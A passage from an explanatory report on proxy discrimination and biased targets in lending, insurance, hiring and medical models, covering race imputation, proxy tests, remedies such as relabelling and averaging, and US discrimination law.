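One way an auditor can use the probabilities is to set a cut-off and treat everybody above it as a member of the group. With a cut-off of 80%, the CFPB would have counted 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, including 1,084 who were not, when 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. A cut-off can make a gap in outcomes look too small, because wrongly labelled people blur the difference between the groups. It can also make the gap look too large if lenders reject applicants from heavily Black areas more often, because the people who pass the cut-off for Black applicants live mostly in those areas.

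The other way is to count each person in every group, weighted by the probability that they belong to it. Suppose 100 applicants, half Black and half white, share a surname and a neighbourhood. The lender approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black ones. BISG gives every applicant a 50% chance of being Black, so the estimated approval rate is 70% for both groups and the gap disappears. McCartan and colleagues prove that, with two groups and accurate probabilities, weighting understates the gap whenever one group does worse within every combination of surname and area. Among North Carolina voters, the usual BISG estimate of the gap between Black and white registration as Democrats was 24.1 percentage points, while the true gap was 54.6.

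AFSA, a trade association of lenders, reported that the weighted method instead overstates disparities in lending. AFSA had an interest in that result because the CFPB used the method to look for discrimination by lenders. But the result is possible, because the proof assumes accurate probabilities, and the CFPB's came from the whole adult population, which differs from loan applicants. In the CFPB's own test, the BISG estimate of the Black share of mortgage applicants was 7.5%, compared with 6.2% by self-report.

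McCartan and colleagues' correction, BIRDiE, raised the North Carolina estimate to 48.5 points. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, shows that marriage can violate this assumption. A version of BISG that also uses first names correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, partly because many women take the surname of a husband of another race. Among Asian women in North Carolina who had taken such a surname, using their earlier surname raised the share classified correctly from 13.5% to 40.1%.

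Such women made up 13% of the Asian women in Dasanaike's data. Suppose BISG gives them an average 10% probability of being Asian and gives other Asian women 60%. They would then carry only about 2% of the weight in any estimate for Asian women. If lenders approved them 10 percentage points more often than other Asian women, the estimated approval rate for Asian women would be about one percentage point too low.

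### Testing one input at a time

Once auditors know or have estimated each person's group, they can look for proxy features. Lenders often start by measuring an input's correlation with group membership, or its mutual information, which is how much the input reduces uncertainty about a person's group. Both measures are averages over everyone in the data, so they have the same weakness as the overall association in the previous section's census example.

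Sharma (2026) demonstrated this in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, using simulated data in which 20% of people belong to the group. The table shows three of the features at the strongest association in the published results. For a group of this size, mutual information can range from 0 to 0.50.

| Simulated feature | Largest share of group members at any value or range | Mutual information | Correlation |
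|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 95% | 0.315 | 0.65 |
| Membership jumps in one part of the range | 91% | 0.147 | 0.02 |
| A rare value, found in 1% of records | 92% | 0.014 | 0.19 |

The rare value identifies group members almost as reliably as the top of the steadily rising feature, but its mutual information is close to zero because it gives little information about the other 99% of people. In the census data described in the previous section, being born in the United States had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam did. An auditor who ranked birthplaces by mutual information would therefore put the United States first, even though it is the least revealing.

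Sharma's distributional proxy test looks for the most revealing part of an input. It divides the input into values or ranges, finds the one with the largest share of group members, and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, measured as how many times more common the value is among members than among other people. The formula is Bayes' rule, under which the odds of membership at that value are B times the odds in the whole population. If B is 19 and the group is half the population, T is 9.5 ÷ (0.5 + 9.5), or 0.95. If B is still 19 but the group is 3% of the population, T is 0.57 ÷ (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37.

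A fixed 95% threshold would be much harder to reach for the smaller group, because the value would have to be about 614 times as common among its members as among others. An auditor using that threshold would hardly ever find a proxy for a small minority.

The result depends largely on the choice of B. In the previous section's lending example, group B makes up half the customers but 80% of the second postcode, so living there is four times as common in group B as in group A. The postcode passes the test when B is 19, although it predicts default only because of group membership. When B is 3, the threshold falls to 75%, and the test flags the postcode but not missed payments, because group B makes up 69% of the customers who missed one. This result is correct only by luck, because the test doesn't measure what an input predicts.

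The test also examines each input separately. When B is 19, the lender's postcode, first name and music data each pass, although together they can show a customer's group with near certainty. Sharma acknowledges this limit and says that checks for disparate impact must cover such combinations.

For numerical inputs, the auditor must also choose how finely to divide the range. Some very small ranges will contain only group members by chance, while large ones can hide a smaller range where group members are concentrated. Estimating group membership can also make a group's share of a range look smaller than it is. If an estimator gives members an average probability of 90% and everyone else 10%, a range that is 95% group members appears to be only 86%, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. That correction fails for postcodes if the auditor used addresses to estimate race.

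Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The simulations support the criticism of averages, but a lender that chooses its own B can set it high enough to keep the inputs it wants.

### Testing all the inputs together

An auditor can look for combinations of inputs that act as proxies by training a second model to predict the protected characteristic from all the inputs at once. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) applies this method to 172,559 policyholders of a European insurer. Eleven inputs together predicted gender only weakly, scoring 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. This score is also an average, so it could hide a small group whose gender the inputs reveal exactly. It measures only proxy capacity, and a pricing model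 may not use what the inputs reveal about gender.

Auditors measure an input's influence to test whether a model uses it. A simple method is to shuffle the input's values among customers and record how much worse the predictions become. In the insurer's data, the same category of one unnamed input ranked first for predicting both claims and gender, which makes it an obvious candidate for closer study. But shuffling can't show how much of the category's influence on claims comes from its link with gender.

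Abootalebi and colleagues' main measure separates the two. They estimate what a man and a woman with the same other characteristics would each cost. A price that ignores gender is an average of these two costs, weighted by the chance that the customer is a man or a woman. An input such as age can therefore change the price in two ways, by changing the expected costs (the direct effect) or by changing the weights (the proxy effect). For a small change in an input, and with gender recorded as man or woman,

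proxy effect = change in the probability of being a woman × (expected cost for a woman − expected cost for a man)

In a set of motor insurance records, women's expected claims were about 33% below those of otherwise similar men, and older policyholders were slightly less likely to be women. Suppose a 40-year-old man costs $100 to insure and a woman of the same age $67.30. In the fitted model, the chance that a policyholder is a woman is 36.8% at age 40 and 34.4% at age 50. Weighting the two costs by the chance of each sex gives a price of about $87.98 at 40. Changing only that chance to its value at 50 raises the price by 78 cents. The customer pays this extra amount because 50-year-old policyholders are more likely than 40-year-olds to be men.

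Proxy effects were also small in the other insurer's data. When the researchers changed one input at a time, the typical direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium and the typical proxy effect was 0.24%. The two effects could also move the price in opposite directions. The category that ranked first directly lowered expected claims, but customers in it were more likely to be women, which raised the price slightly because women had more claims than otherwise similar men. These results cover only gender in two portfolios, and the researchers cite other work that found strong proxy effects for ethnicity in motor insurance.

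This measure would classify the effect of the lender's postcode variable as entirely proxy and the effect of missed payments as entirely direct, which agrees with Prince and Schwarcz. It requires the protected characteristic and claims of at least a sample of customers, and it treats the recorded claims as correct. If those records have label bias, the measure can't distinguish a real difference between the groups from an error in the records.

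### Explaining a single decision

An applicant who suspects discrimination may care more about one decision than about averages. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define an explanation as a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of them. They count a case as proxy discrimination if the explanation leaves out the protected characteristic but everyone who fits it in the real world has that characteristic.

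One example uses German credit data. A model rates a man named Yahya as a good risk, and the explanation consists of his age group, his savings, the length of his last loan, and the fact that he is single and wants to buy a car. The explanation doesn't mention gender, but the data contain no single woman who wants to buy a car, so it can apply only to men. Yahya's good rating therefore counts as biased in his favour.

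This method can uncover combinations of inputs that no test of single features would find. But it depends on a rule about the world that the researchers learned from one data set, in this case that single women don't borrow to buy cars. A single counterexample would break the rule, and the method would no longer flag the decision, even if 99% of the people who fit the explanation were men. Gaps in the data can also produce a false rule. The auditor also needs to establish how the model would treat every possible applicant with the same five facts, which usually requires access to the model.

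### What outsiders can establish

A hospital that buys a risk score can compare the health of patients with equal scores without the vendor's help, because it has the scores and its own medical records. If Black patients turn out to be sicker at the same score, the hospital has shown that the score disadvantages them, but not why. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through the skin. They measure the right quantity, but less accurately in Black patients, probably because developers calibrated them mainly on white patients. A score with this kind of fault could produce the same gap as one trained on a biased target.

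A hospital has to know a model's target to tell whether a disparity comes from the target or from the model's inputs or training data. If groups of patients with the same score have the same average outcome on the target but different needs, the target is at fault. If their average outcomes on the target differ, the fault lies in the inputs or training data. Vendors may not share their training data, but the hospital can ask for it, and can sometimes find the target in the promotional material.

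Auditors who can only submit test cases learn less than those with more access. They can change one input and see whether the output changes. If it does, that is strong evidence that the input influences the output. Paired advertisements work in a similar way, but they don't show whether the platform's predictions are accurate. Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that an input has through other inputs, for example when a job applicant's degree subject is related to their years of programming experience.

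Without the training data, outside auditors can't apply Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy. They can measure how well postcodes predict race in public data, but the vendor's customers may live in different places. A company can also give a reviewer too little information, as Meta did with Guidehouse.

Some errors cannot be found even with full access. In the previous section's example of unrecorded defaults, nothing in the training data shows that defaults are missing. An employee with every file would still need a second source, such as bank statements, to find them.

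## How developers correct them: new targets, changed inputs and constraints

A lender that uses bank statements to find defaults missing from its records can also train a new model on those defaults. Retraining a system on a target closer to its goal is called relabelling. In a system that scored patients by their health costs, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and relabelling cut this gap by 84%. Developers without a better record can estimate the errors in the one they have, change the model's inputs, or restrict the decisions based on its scores.

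### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

Doctors judge knee arthritis partly from X-rays. A radiologist grades the damage on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade doesn't reflect some of the damage that causes it.

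A model trained to predict radiologists' grades would miss the same damage. In 2021 Emma Pierson and four co-authors instead trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others. A pain score of 100, the maximum, means no pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than the rest, nearly all of whom were white. The table shows how much of this gap, and of two others, disappears when the researchers compare knees with equally severe damage.

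| Gap in pain between | Explained by the radiologist's grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| People without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The network's only input is the X-ray, so stress at home can't affect its predictions unless the X-ray somehow reveals who the patient is. The researchers checked for this and found that the network still predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. The network explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did when the training data were diverse, but only 2.3 times as much when they included no Black patients.

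Patients with worse grades are more likely to have a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that offers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage with the network instead of the radiologist's grade, keeping the number of knees counted as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The study is good evidence that the grades miss painful damage. It is weak evidence about whom to operate on, because nobody has shown that the extra patients would benefit from surgery. The network also accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it uses.

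According to National Academies slides about the study, a practical obstacle is that X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find than X-rays with radiologists' readings, which every hospital stores.

### Combining several measures

A developer with several imperfect measures can combine them, as the maker of the health-cost score did with its index of predicted health and cost. If spending understates group B's need by 25%, diagnoses understate it by 10%, and blood tests measure it accurately, an equal-weighted average understates it by about 12%. That is better than using spending alone but worse than using blood tests alone, so combining measures helps most when the developer doesn't know which one is best.

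Combining several measures into one target does not remove an error that all the measures share. If people in one group rarely see a doctor, their spending, diagnoses and prescriptions will all understate how ill they are. Developers also have to choose how much weight to give each measure, and a poor choice can bring back most of the bias.

### Modelling the errors in the records

In the earlier diabetes example, doctors found 80% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. A developer who knows these percentages can correct a diagnosis model by dividing its predictions for each group by that group's percentage. A predicted diagnosis rate of 1.2% then means a true risk of 1.5% in group A and 2% in group B.

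*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct during training for recorded labels that differ from the true ones. One part of the system predicts the true label. Another part, which the developer writes as a few logical rules, converts that prediction into the probability of each recorded label. Training adjusts the first part until the converted predictions match the records. The developer then discards the conversion and uses the first part's predictions.

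For a yes-or-no label and two groups, the conversion needs up to four rates: for each group, the chance that a true "yes" is recorded as "no" and the chance that a true "no" is recorded as "yes". The developer can't work out these rates from the recorded labels alone, because different rates can produce the same records. If 12% of group B have a diagnosis, perhaps 20% are ill and doctors find 60% of them, or perhaps 15% are ill and doctors find 80%. The rates therefore have to come from outside knowledge or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels, such as a survey that includes blood tests.

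Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on data about 856 students with known exam results. In earlier research, people who had been primed to be biased against boys guessed which students would pass. The researchers trained their model on these guesses, assuming the error rates were known, and it predicted the real results better than standard fairness methods did. The standard methods looked better when the researchers scored every model against the biased guesses, so a developer with no true labels could easily have picked the wrong one.

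In simulations, small mistakes in the assumed error rates did little harm. Misdescribing the pattern of errors is a greater risk. If doctors miss more diabetes in group B's young men than in its older women, a single correction for the group will be too small for the men and too large for the women. The researchers saw a related problem in photographs labelled for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Correcting for three characteristics linked to labelling errors worked much better than correcting for one.

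### Scoring applicants against a rubric

Admissions offices have no true label for merit from which to calculate these error rates. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, keep the biased target but limit what a model can learn from it. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the true labels. They then created biased scores by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting an average of *b* points from women's.

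Developers usually feed text to such a model as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a document. The embeddings had no entry for gender, but another model could recover it from them almost perfectly. To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The average advantage of the male version is

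advantage = baseline + 2*b* × change in the estimated chance that the applicant is a man

Switching versions changed that chance by 0.91. If *b* is 1, men have an unfair advantage of 2 points in the training scores, and the model reproduces 1.82 of those points. With inputs that revealed nothing about gender, it would reproduce none. When *b* reached 2.5, the model put almost no women in the top fifth.

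The baseline advantage, measured with unbiased training scores, was −0.64, so the model favoured the female versions even though the target was assumed to be sound. Isley and colleagues think the cause was omitted-variable bias. The embeddings may have missed a relevant quality that is more common among the women, such as experience in public service, leading the model to use signs of gender in its place. The researchers suggest that this could also explain why Amazon's software marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blame on biased hiring records. The remedy depends on the cause, since label bias calls for a better target or fewer inputs, while an omitted variable calls for another input.

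Three common corrections did poorly here. When the researchers masked names, pronouns and other cues, a model could still recover gender fairly well from what was left. Removing everything in the embeddings that correlates with gender pushes a model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their numbers among applicants, even if one group is stronger. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions brought the measured advantage to zero but also cancelled the 0.64 points that stood in for real qualifications, so fewer women got in and the class was weaker.

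Isley and colleagues' own method replaces the embeddings with a rubric. They worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that matter in an application, such as grades, work experience and what referees wrote. A language model scored every application on each item, and the final model used only those scores. It showed almost no gender bias at any value of *b*, and the applicants it ranked in the top fifth had the highest true scores and the best gender balance of all the methods. Adding the embeddings back improved the model's predictions of the biased scores but worsened its predictions of the true ones, much like the extra inputs in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' hospital model.

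The test favours the rubric, because the "true" scores came from officers in the programme whose criteria the rubric lists. The test also used an artificial bias that depended only on gender. When the researchers simulated evaluators who favoured economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom are men, the rubric model chose weaker classes as the bias grew. Degree subject is in the rubric, so the model could learn this favouritism directly.

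### Deleting or adjusting a proxy feature

The simplest way to deal with a proxy feature is to delete it. The hypothetical lender can delete the postcode without losing accuracy, because it adds no information when the model already uses customers' records of missed payments. If the lender deleted those records, it could no longer tell risky customers from safe ones within either group.

Sharma proposes a compromise for inputs that both predict the target and reveal group membership. A second model, the adjuster, uses the other inputs to calculate a correction for each person and adds it to the proxy feature. It is trained to reduce the group's share of the people at the feature's most revealing value or range while keeping the corrections small. It needs group membership data only during training.

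Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. People in the census category "some other race" made up 12% of the population but 29% of those with the least education.

| Education variable | Group's largest share at any level | Gain in ranking accuracy over deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.001 |
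| Light adjustment | 24% | 0.009 |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 0.008 |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 0.005 |
| Deleted | 11% | 0 |

Even deletion reduced ranking accuracy very little. In simulated data with more useful proxy features, the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of the gain, and all of them passed Sharma's test for proxies.

One weakness that these figures don't show is that a sufficiently flexible final model could work out the adjuster's correction and subtract it, because the model receives the same inputs that the adjuster used to calculate it. Education alone reveals less about group membership than before, but all the inputs together reveal just as much.

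### Averaging over the protected characteristic

In 2022, Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed a remedy for combinations of inputs that act as proxies in insurance pricing. As Abootalebi and colleagues explain it, the insurer first fits a model that includes the protected characteristic, such as gender. For each customer, it then predicts the cost of insuring a man and a woman who are otherwise identical to that customer, and averages the two predictions using the same weights for everybody. The natural weights are the shares of men and women among all customers. The insurer doesn't need to know a new customer's gender to quote a price.

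In this invented example, an insurer has equal numbers of builders and nurses, and half its customers are women.

| | Cost of a man | Cost of a woman | Share of women | Price from a model without gender | Price after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | $600 | $400 | 20% | $560 | $500 |
| Nurses | $550 | $350 | 80% | $390 | $450 |

Under a model that omits gender, builders pay 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $400 = $560 and nurses pay $390. Only $50 of this $170 difference comes from the job. The other $120 arises because most builders are men. If the prices for men and women are averaged with equal weights, builders pay 0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $400 = $500 and nurses pay $450, which leaves only the $50 difference due to the job.

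The insurer collects the same total as before, but women now pay more. Their average premium rises from $424 to $460, while men's falls from $526 to $490. Nurses had been getting a discount for probably being women, and averaging takes it away from all of them. (If the gap between men and women differed by job, the total could change too, and the insurer would have to rescale its prices.)

Averaging can also remove some label bias. In the earlier hospital example, it would replace the separate rates of $2,000 and $1,500 per chronic condition with $1,750 for everyone, which ranks patients correctly by need. But it doesn't help if the model uses last year's spending as an input, because that spending was already lower for group B. And if the groups' real needs differ among people who are otherwise alike, averaging removes that difference from the predictions too.

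### The dispute over race in medical scores

Many medical scores use race as an explicit input. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) made the best-known case against this practice. For example, one equation estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Its developers had found higher average creatinine in Black people, which some attributed to greater muscle mass. They therefore multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by 1.159, so an estimate of 50 became 58, which made the kidneys look healthier. Vyas and colleagues argued that this could delay specialist care and transplants for a group with higher rates of kidney failure. Defenders of the adjustment warned that dropping it could lead to overtreatment.

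A heart failure score that Vyas and colleagues criticised adds three points for every patient who is not Black, and its publisher gave no reason. A childbirth calculator lowered the estimated chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean for Black and Hispanic women. In the study behind it, marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success, but the developers left those out. Vyas and colleagues asked clinicians to consider whether each adjustment for race is likely to relieve or worsen inequities. *Race, ethnicity, and considerations for data collection and analysis in research studies* (2024) says that doctors should avoid race-adjusted tools altogether, because such tools treat a social category as a biological one.

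KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools, as critics have urged. An equation for estimating kidney function without using race appeared in 2021, but McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations called for its use in decisions about medicines too.

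*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes the concern that leaving race out of a model makes predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give a specific reason to keep it. When doctors ask about relatives with cancer, the answers may be less complete for Black patients. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (2022), a study of 522,105 patients, found that the completeness of family history records varied with race, ethnicity, sex and language.

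In Zink and colleagues' data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 80% for white participants and by only 2% for Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it underestimates the risk for Black patients with no recorded history.

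Adding race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Ranking accuracy barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.613. Incomplete family histories probably explain only part of the shift. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer. If a tenth of them did have affected relatives, and this raised their risk by 80%, the group's average risk would rise by only 8%. Zink and colleagues say differences in screening, access to care and environment probably contribute too.

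The two sides are partly discussing different uses of race. The kidney adjustment rested on a doubtful biological explanation and made Black patients look healthier, while the cancer model uses race to adjust for a documented fault in the data and makes more Black patients eligible for screening. Vyas and colleagues' own question would favour keeping race in the cancer model. Whether to include race also depends on the target, because Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may fail when the label is biased, as in the diabetes model that learned how often doctors diagnose each group. Recording family history properly would help all patients without using race in the model.

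### Reweighting and fairness constraints

Developers can also keep the target and inputs and make the model's decisions more equal in other ways. One way is to reweight past cases, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model. Suppose an employer hired 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. If hiring had been unrelated to group, the employer would have hired 45 from each. The developer gives each hired A applicant a weight of 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 and each hired B applicant a weight of 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5, and adjusts the weights of rejected applicants in the same way. The developer then trains the model on the weighted records, in which both groups have a 45% hiring rate.

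A fairness constraint limits how far groups' selection rates or error rates may differ, for example to two percentage points. Developers then train the most accurate model they can within that limit. They can also apply a separate cut-off to each group's scores from an existing model, or adjust decisions while the system is running, as Meta did with its Variance Reduction System.

Requiring equal selection rates makes sense if the groups are equally qualified and the records wrongly show a difference. If the groups really differ, the constraint removes the real difference along with the false one. In simulations with both kinds of difference, Adriaensen and colleagues found that the standard methods reduced the gap to zero, while the model of label error removed only the false part.

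Equal error rates allow for differences between the groups, but the developer can only count errors against the recorded target. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in each group need extra care. The hospital's records show high costs for all 200 in group A but for only 100 in group B, because the other 100 receive too little treatment. If the developer equalises both error rates using these records, the calculation still treats those 100 patients as not needing extra care.

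| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need extra care | 200 | 200 |
| Patients recorded as high-cost | 200 | 100 |
| High-cost patients selected | 150 (75%) | 75 (75%) |
| Other patients selected | 40 of 800 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| **Patients in need who are selected** | **150 (75%)** | **80 (40%)** |

The model misses a quarter of the patients in need in group A and 60% of those in group B, although it treats the groups identically when measured against the hospital's records. The last row assumes that the 100 patients whose need is missing from the records have the same 5% chance of selection as others without high costs. Even if all 45 places in that row went to these 100 patients, the programme would reach only 60% of those in need in group B.

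### Less discriminatory alternatives in lending

Many models can predict repayment about equally well, and some reject fewer people from a disadvantaged group. A lender can search for such a model by varying the inputs and settings, or by training the model against a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the score. US lenders call the result a less discriminatory alternative. They often compare models by the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's.

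The hypothetical lender's postcode model approves 20% of group B and 80% of group A, a ratio of 0.25. The model that uses missed payments approves 45% and 75%, a ratio of 0.6, and is also more accurate. A lender should switch in this case, though the new ratio is still below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb.

Improvements may be smaller in real credit models, since dropping any one input from the Federal Reserve's model barely changed most groups' average scores. But the economists removed only one input at a time and did not look for the fairest model, so a wider search could find larger improvements.

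If an alternative model is less accurate, the lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Sharma describes an argument that lenders need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet their "business objective", however they define it. This argument gives lenders a lot of freedom, and it is weaker still when the target is biased. The rubric model was worse than the models it was compared with at predicting the biased scores but better at predicting the true ones. A lender that judged alternatives only by its own records could reject a similar model as inaccurate.

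### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies, counting accuracy against the goal where the evidence allows it.

| Remedy | Extra data needed | Effect on accuracy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target | A record closer to the goal | Better for the goal, usually worse for the old target | The organisation that collects the data, and people who ranked high only on the old target |
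| Model of label error | Error rates, usually from a sample with true labels | Better if the error rates and assumptions are right | People whose records err in ways the model doesn't describe |
| Rubric | Experts' time | Better for the goal in one test with artificial bias | The organisation, and applicants with strengths the rubric omits |
| Deleting an input | None | Worse if the input predicts within groups | Low-risk people whom the input would have identified |
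| Adjusting an input | Group membership, for training | Lost about a tenth to a half of the input's value on census data | The same people, but less so |
| Averaging over the characteristic | Group membership, for training | Worse if the groups' real costs differ | The group with lower costs |
| Keeping race as an input | Every patient's race | Slightly better in the cancer study | Patients who differ from their group's average |
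| Reweighting and constraints | Group membership, for training or testing | Depends on whether the recorded gap is real | People who lose places, sometimes in every group |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Group membership or estimates of it, for testing | Little or none if a close substitute exists | The lender, if the new model predicts repayment less well |

Deleting an input is the cheapest remedy for the organisation because it requires no new data and customers bear some of the effects of any lost accuracy. Collecting data for a better target is the most expensive, but it is the only one of these remedies that supplies the missing information about people whose needs the old records understate.

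## What discrimination law says about proxies and targets

US and EU law each have one rule against treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, and another against neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without good reason. The first rule concerns the reason for a decision, and it fits proxy features better than targets. The second concerns effects and can cover both, but it allows defendants to justify the practice, and they can easily present a model's accuracy as a justification.

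### Proxies chosen on purpose

In the United States, disparate treatment generally requires intent. An employer who rejects applicants from certain postcodes to keep out Black people breaks the law just as one who asks about race does. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's analogy: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." The same reasoning should cover a target, for example if an employer rewards punctuality because it expects this to exclude immigrants.

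The hypothetical lender's model, by contrast, picked up postcodes in training because they improved its predictions, and nobody at the lender chose them for their link with group B. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has held that foreseeing harm to a group is not enough to prove intentional discrimination. The decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm, not merely "in spite of" it. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls these doctrines essentially useless against algorithms, which have no intent, although the people who build them may. Under the Court's test, a company that read the 2019 findings about health costs and kept its cost target to save money would probably not count as discriminating intentionally, because it accepted the harm without seeking it.

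Disparate treatment claims are a greater threat to some of the corrections. A model that keeps race as an input, or a lender that sets a separate cut-off for each racial group, openly treats people differently by race. Fagan cites one scholar who thinks using race in a model may be intentional discrimination, another who thinks some methods of removing bias are not discrimination at all, and a third who would require the same justification as for affirmative action. That justification became much harder to give in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions. Relabelling mostly avoids the problem, since none of the models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on new targets used race. But opponents of affirmative action have also challenged race-neutral admissions criteria that schools chose to increase diversity, and they could make the same argument about the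 choice of a target.

### Disparate impact, step by step

The Supreme Court introduced disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employment case. Congress wrote the burdens of proof into employment law in 1991, and the Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. A case has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
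2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need as well and cause less disparity.

At the first step, the defendant doesn't have to justify anything, but the claimant has to identify the practice that caused the harm. Swisher points out that a model may use a hundred features, none of which causes the disparity alone. If the claimant can discover what the target is, it is easier to single out because it shapes every score.

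However, the disparity may not show up in selection rates. In the health-cost study, Black patients were about 12% of all patients but 17.7% of those the score flagged automatically, so it flagged them at roughly one and a half times the rate of white patients. By the four-fifths rule of thumb, the score seemed to favour them. The disadvantage appeared only when researchers compared equally sick patients, and a claimant would have to persuade a court to make that comparison.

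At the second step, a defendant might have to justify its target. Until this year, the official commentary on US credit rules gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. This requirement might reject more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep it if there was "a demonstrable relationship" between income and creditworthiness. Accuracy is evidence of such a relationship. In their 2016 article, Barocas and Selbst warned that employment law would therefore appear to approve most of what data mining finds.

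In principle, the defendant must justify the model's target as well as its accuracy. An employer whose model predicts punctuality very well still has to explain why the job requires it. This requirement protects people against a target that is irrelevant to the job or loan, but less well against one with label bias. Few judges would doubt that a lender may try to predict default. But if the lender's default records are biased, so is its evidence of accuracy, and the claimant would need another source of evidence to show the bias.

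At the third step, the result can depend on how the defendant described its need at the second. Suppose a hospital says it needs to forecast total spending. Obermeyer and colleagues' avoidable-cost model captured less of that spending than their total-cost model, so the alternative is worse and the hospital wins. If the hospital instead says it needs to prevent emergencies, the avoidable-cost model is better and also selects more Black patients, so the claimant should win on the same data.

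If a court lets a defendant define its need as predicting the target, the target becomes almost impossible to challenge, because a model trained on a different target will usually predict the original one less well. Courts would do better to ask what the organisation uses the score for. A hospital that uses it to allocate places on a care programme should have to show that predicting the target identifies the patients the programme is meant for.

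Regulators can also deal with targets directly. A 2024 rule by the US Department of Health and Human Services extended non-discrimination duties to software that supports decisions about patients. Swisher describes the rule as a response to the health-cost score. The department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly.

### What the courts have decided so far

Two US lawsuits show how far claimants can get with evidence of outcomes alone.

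| Case | Allegations | Rulings |
|---|---|---|
| *Mobley v. Workday* (hiring) | Workday's screening software filtered out applicants who were Black, over forty or disabled. Employers using it rejected Derek Mobley, who is all three, for more than 100 jobs, sometimes by emails sent at 2 a.m. | In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In 2025 it allowed a collective action. |
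| *Huskey v. State Farm* (home insurance) | State Farm's software for processing claims produced statistically significant racial disparities. | In 2023 a federal court in Illinois let one disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. It dismissed claims under two other parts of the Act, but left the plaintiffs free to try again. |

None of these rulings found that the software discriminated. When asked to dismiss a case early, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Allowing a collective action lets others in a similar position join, but does not decide whether the software discriminated. Mobley's disparate-impact claims were still pending when Swisher's essay appeared in 2026.

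In *Mobley*, the court accepted in 2024 that a software company such as Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, even though it doesn't hire for its customers. The vendor often chooses the optimisation target, so a claim against employers alone might miss the company that chose it.

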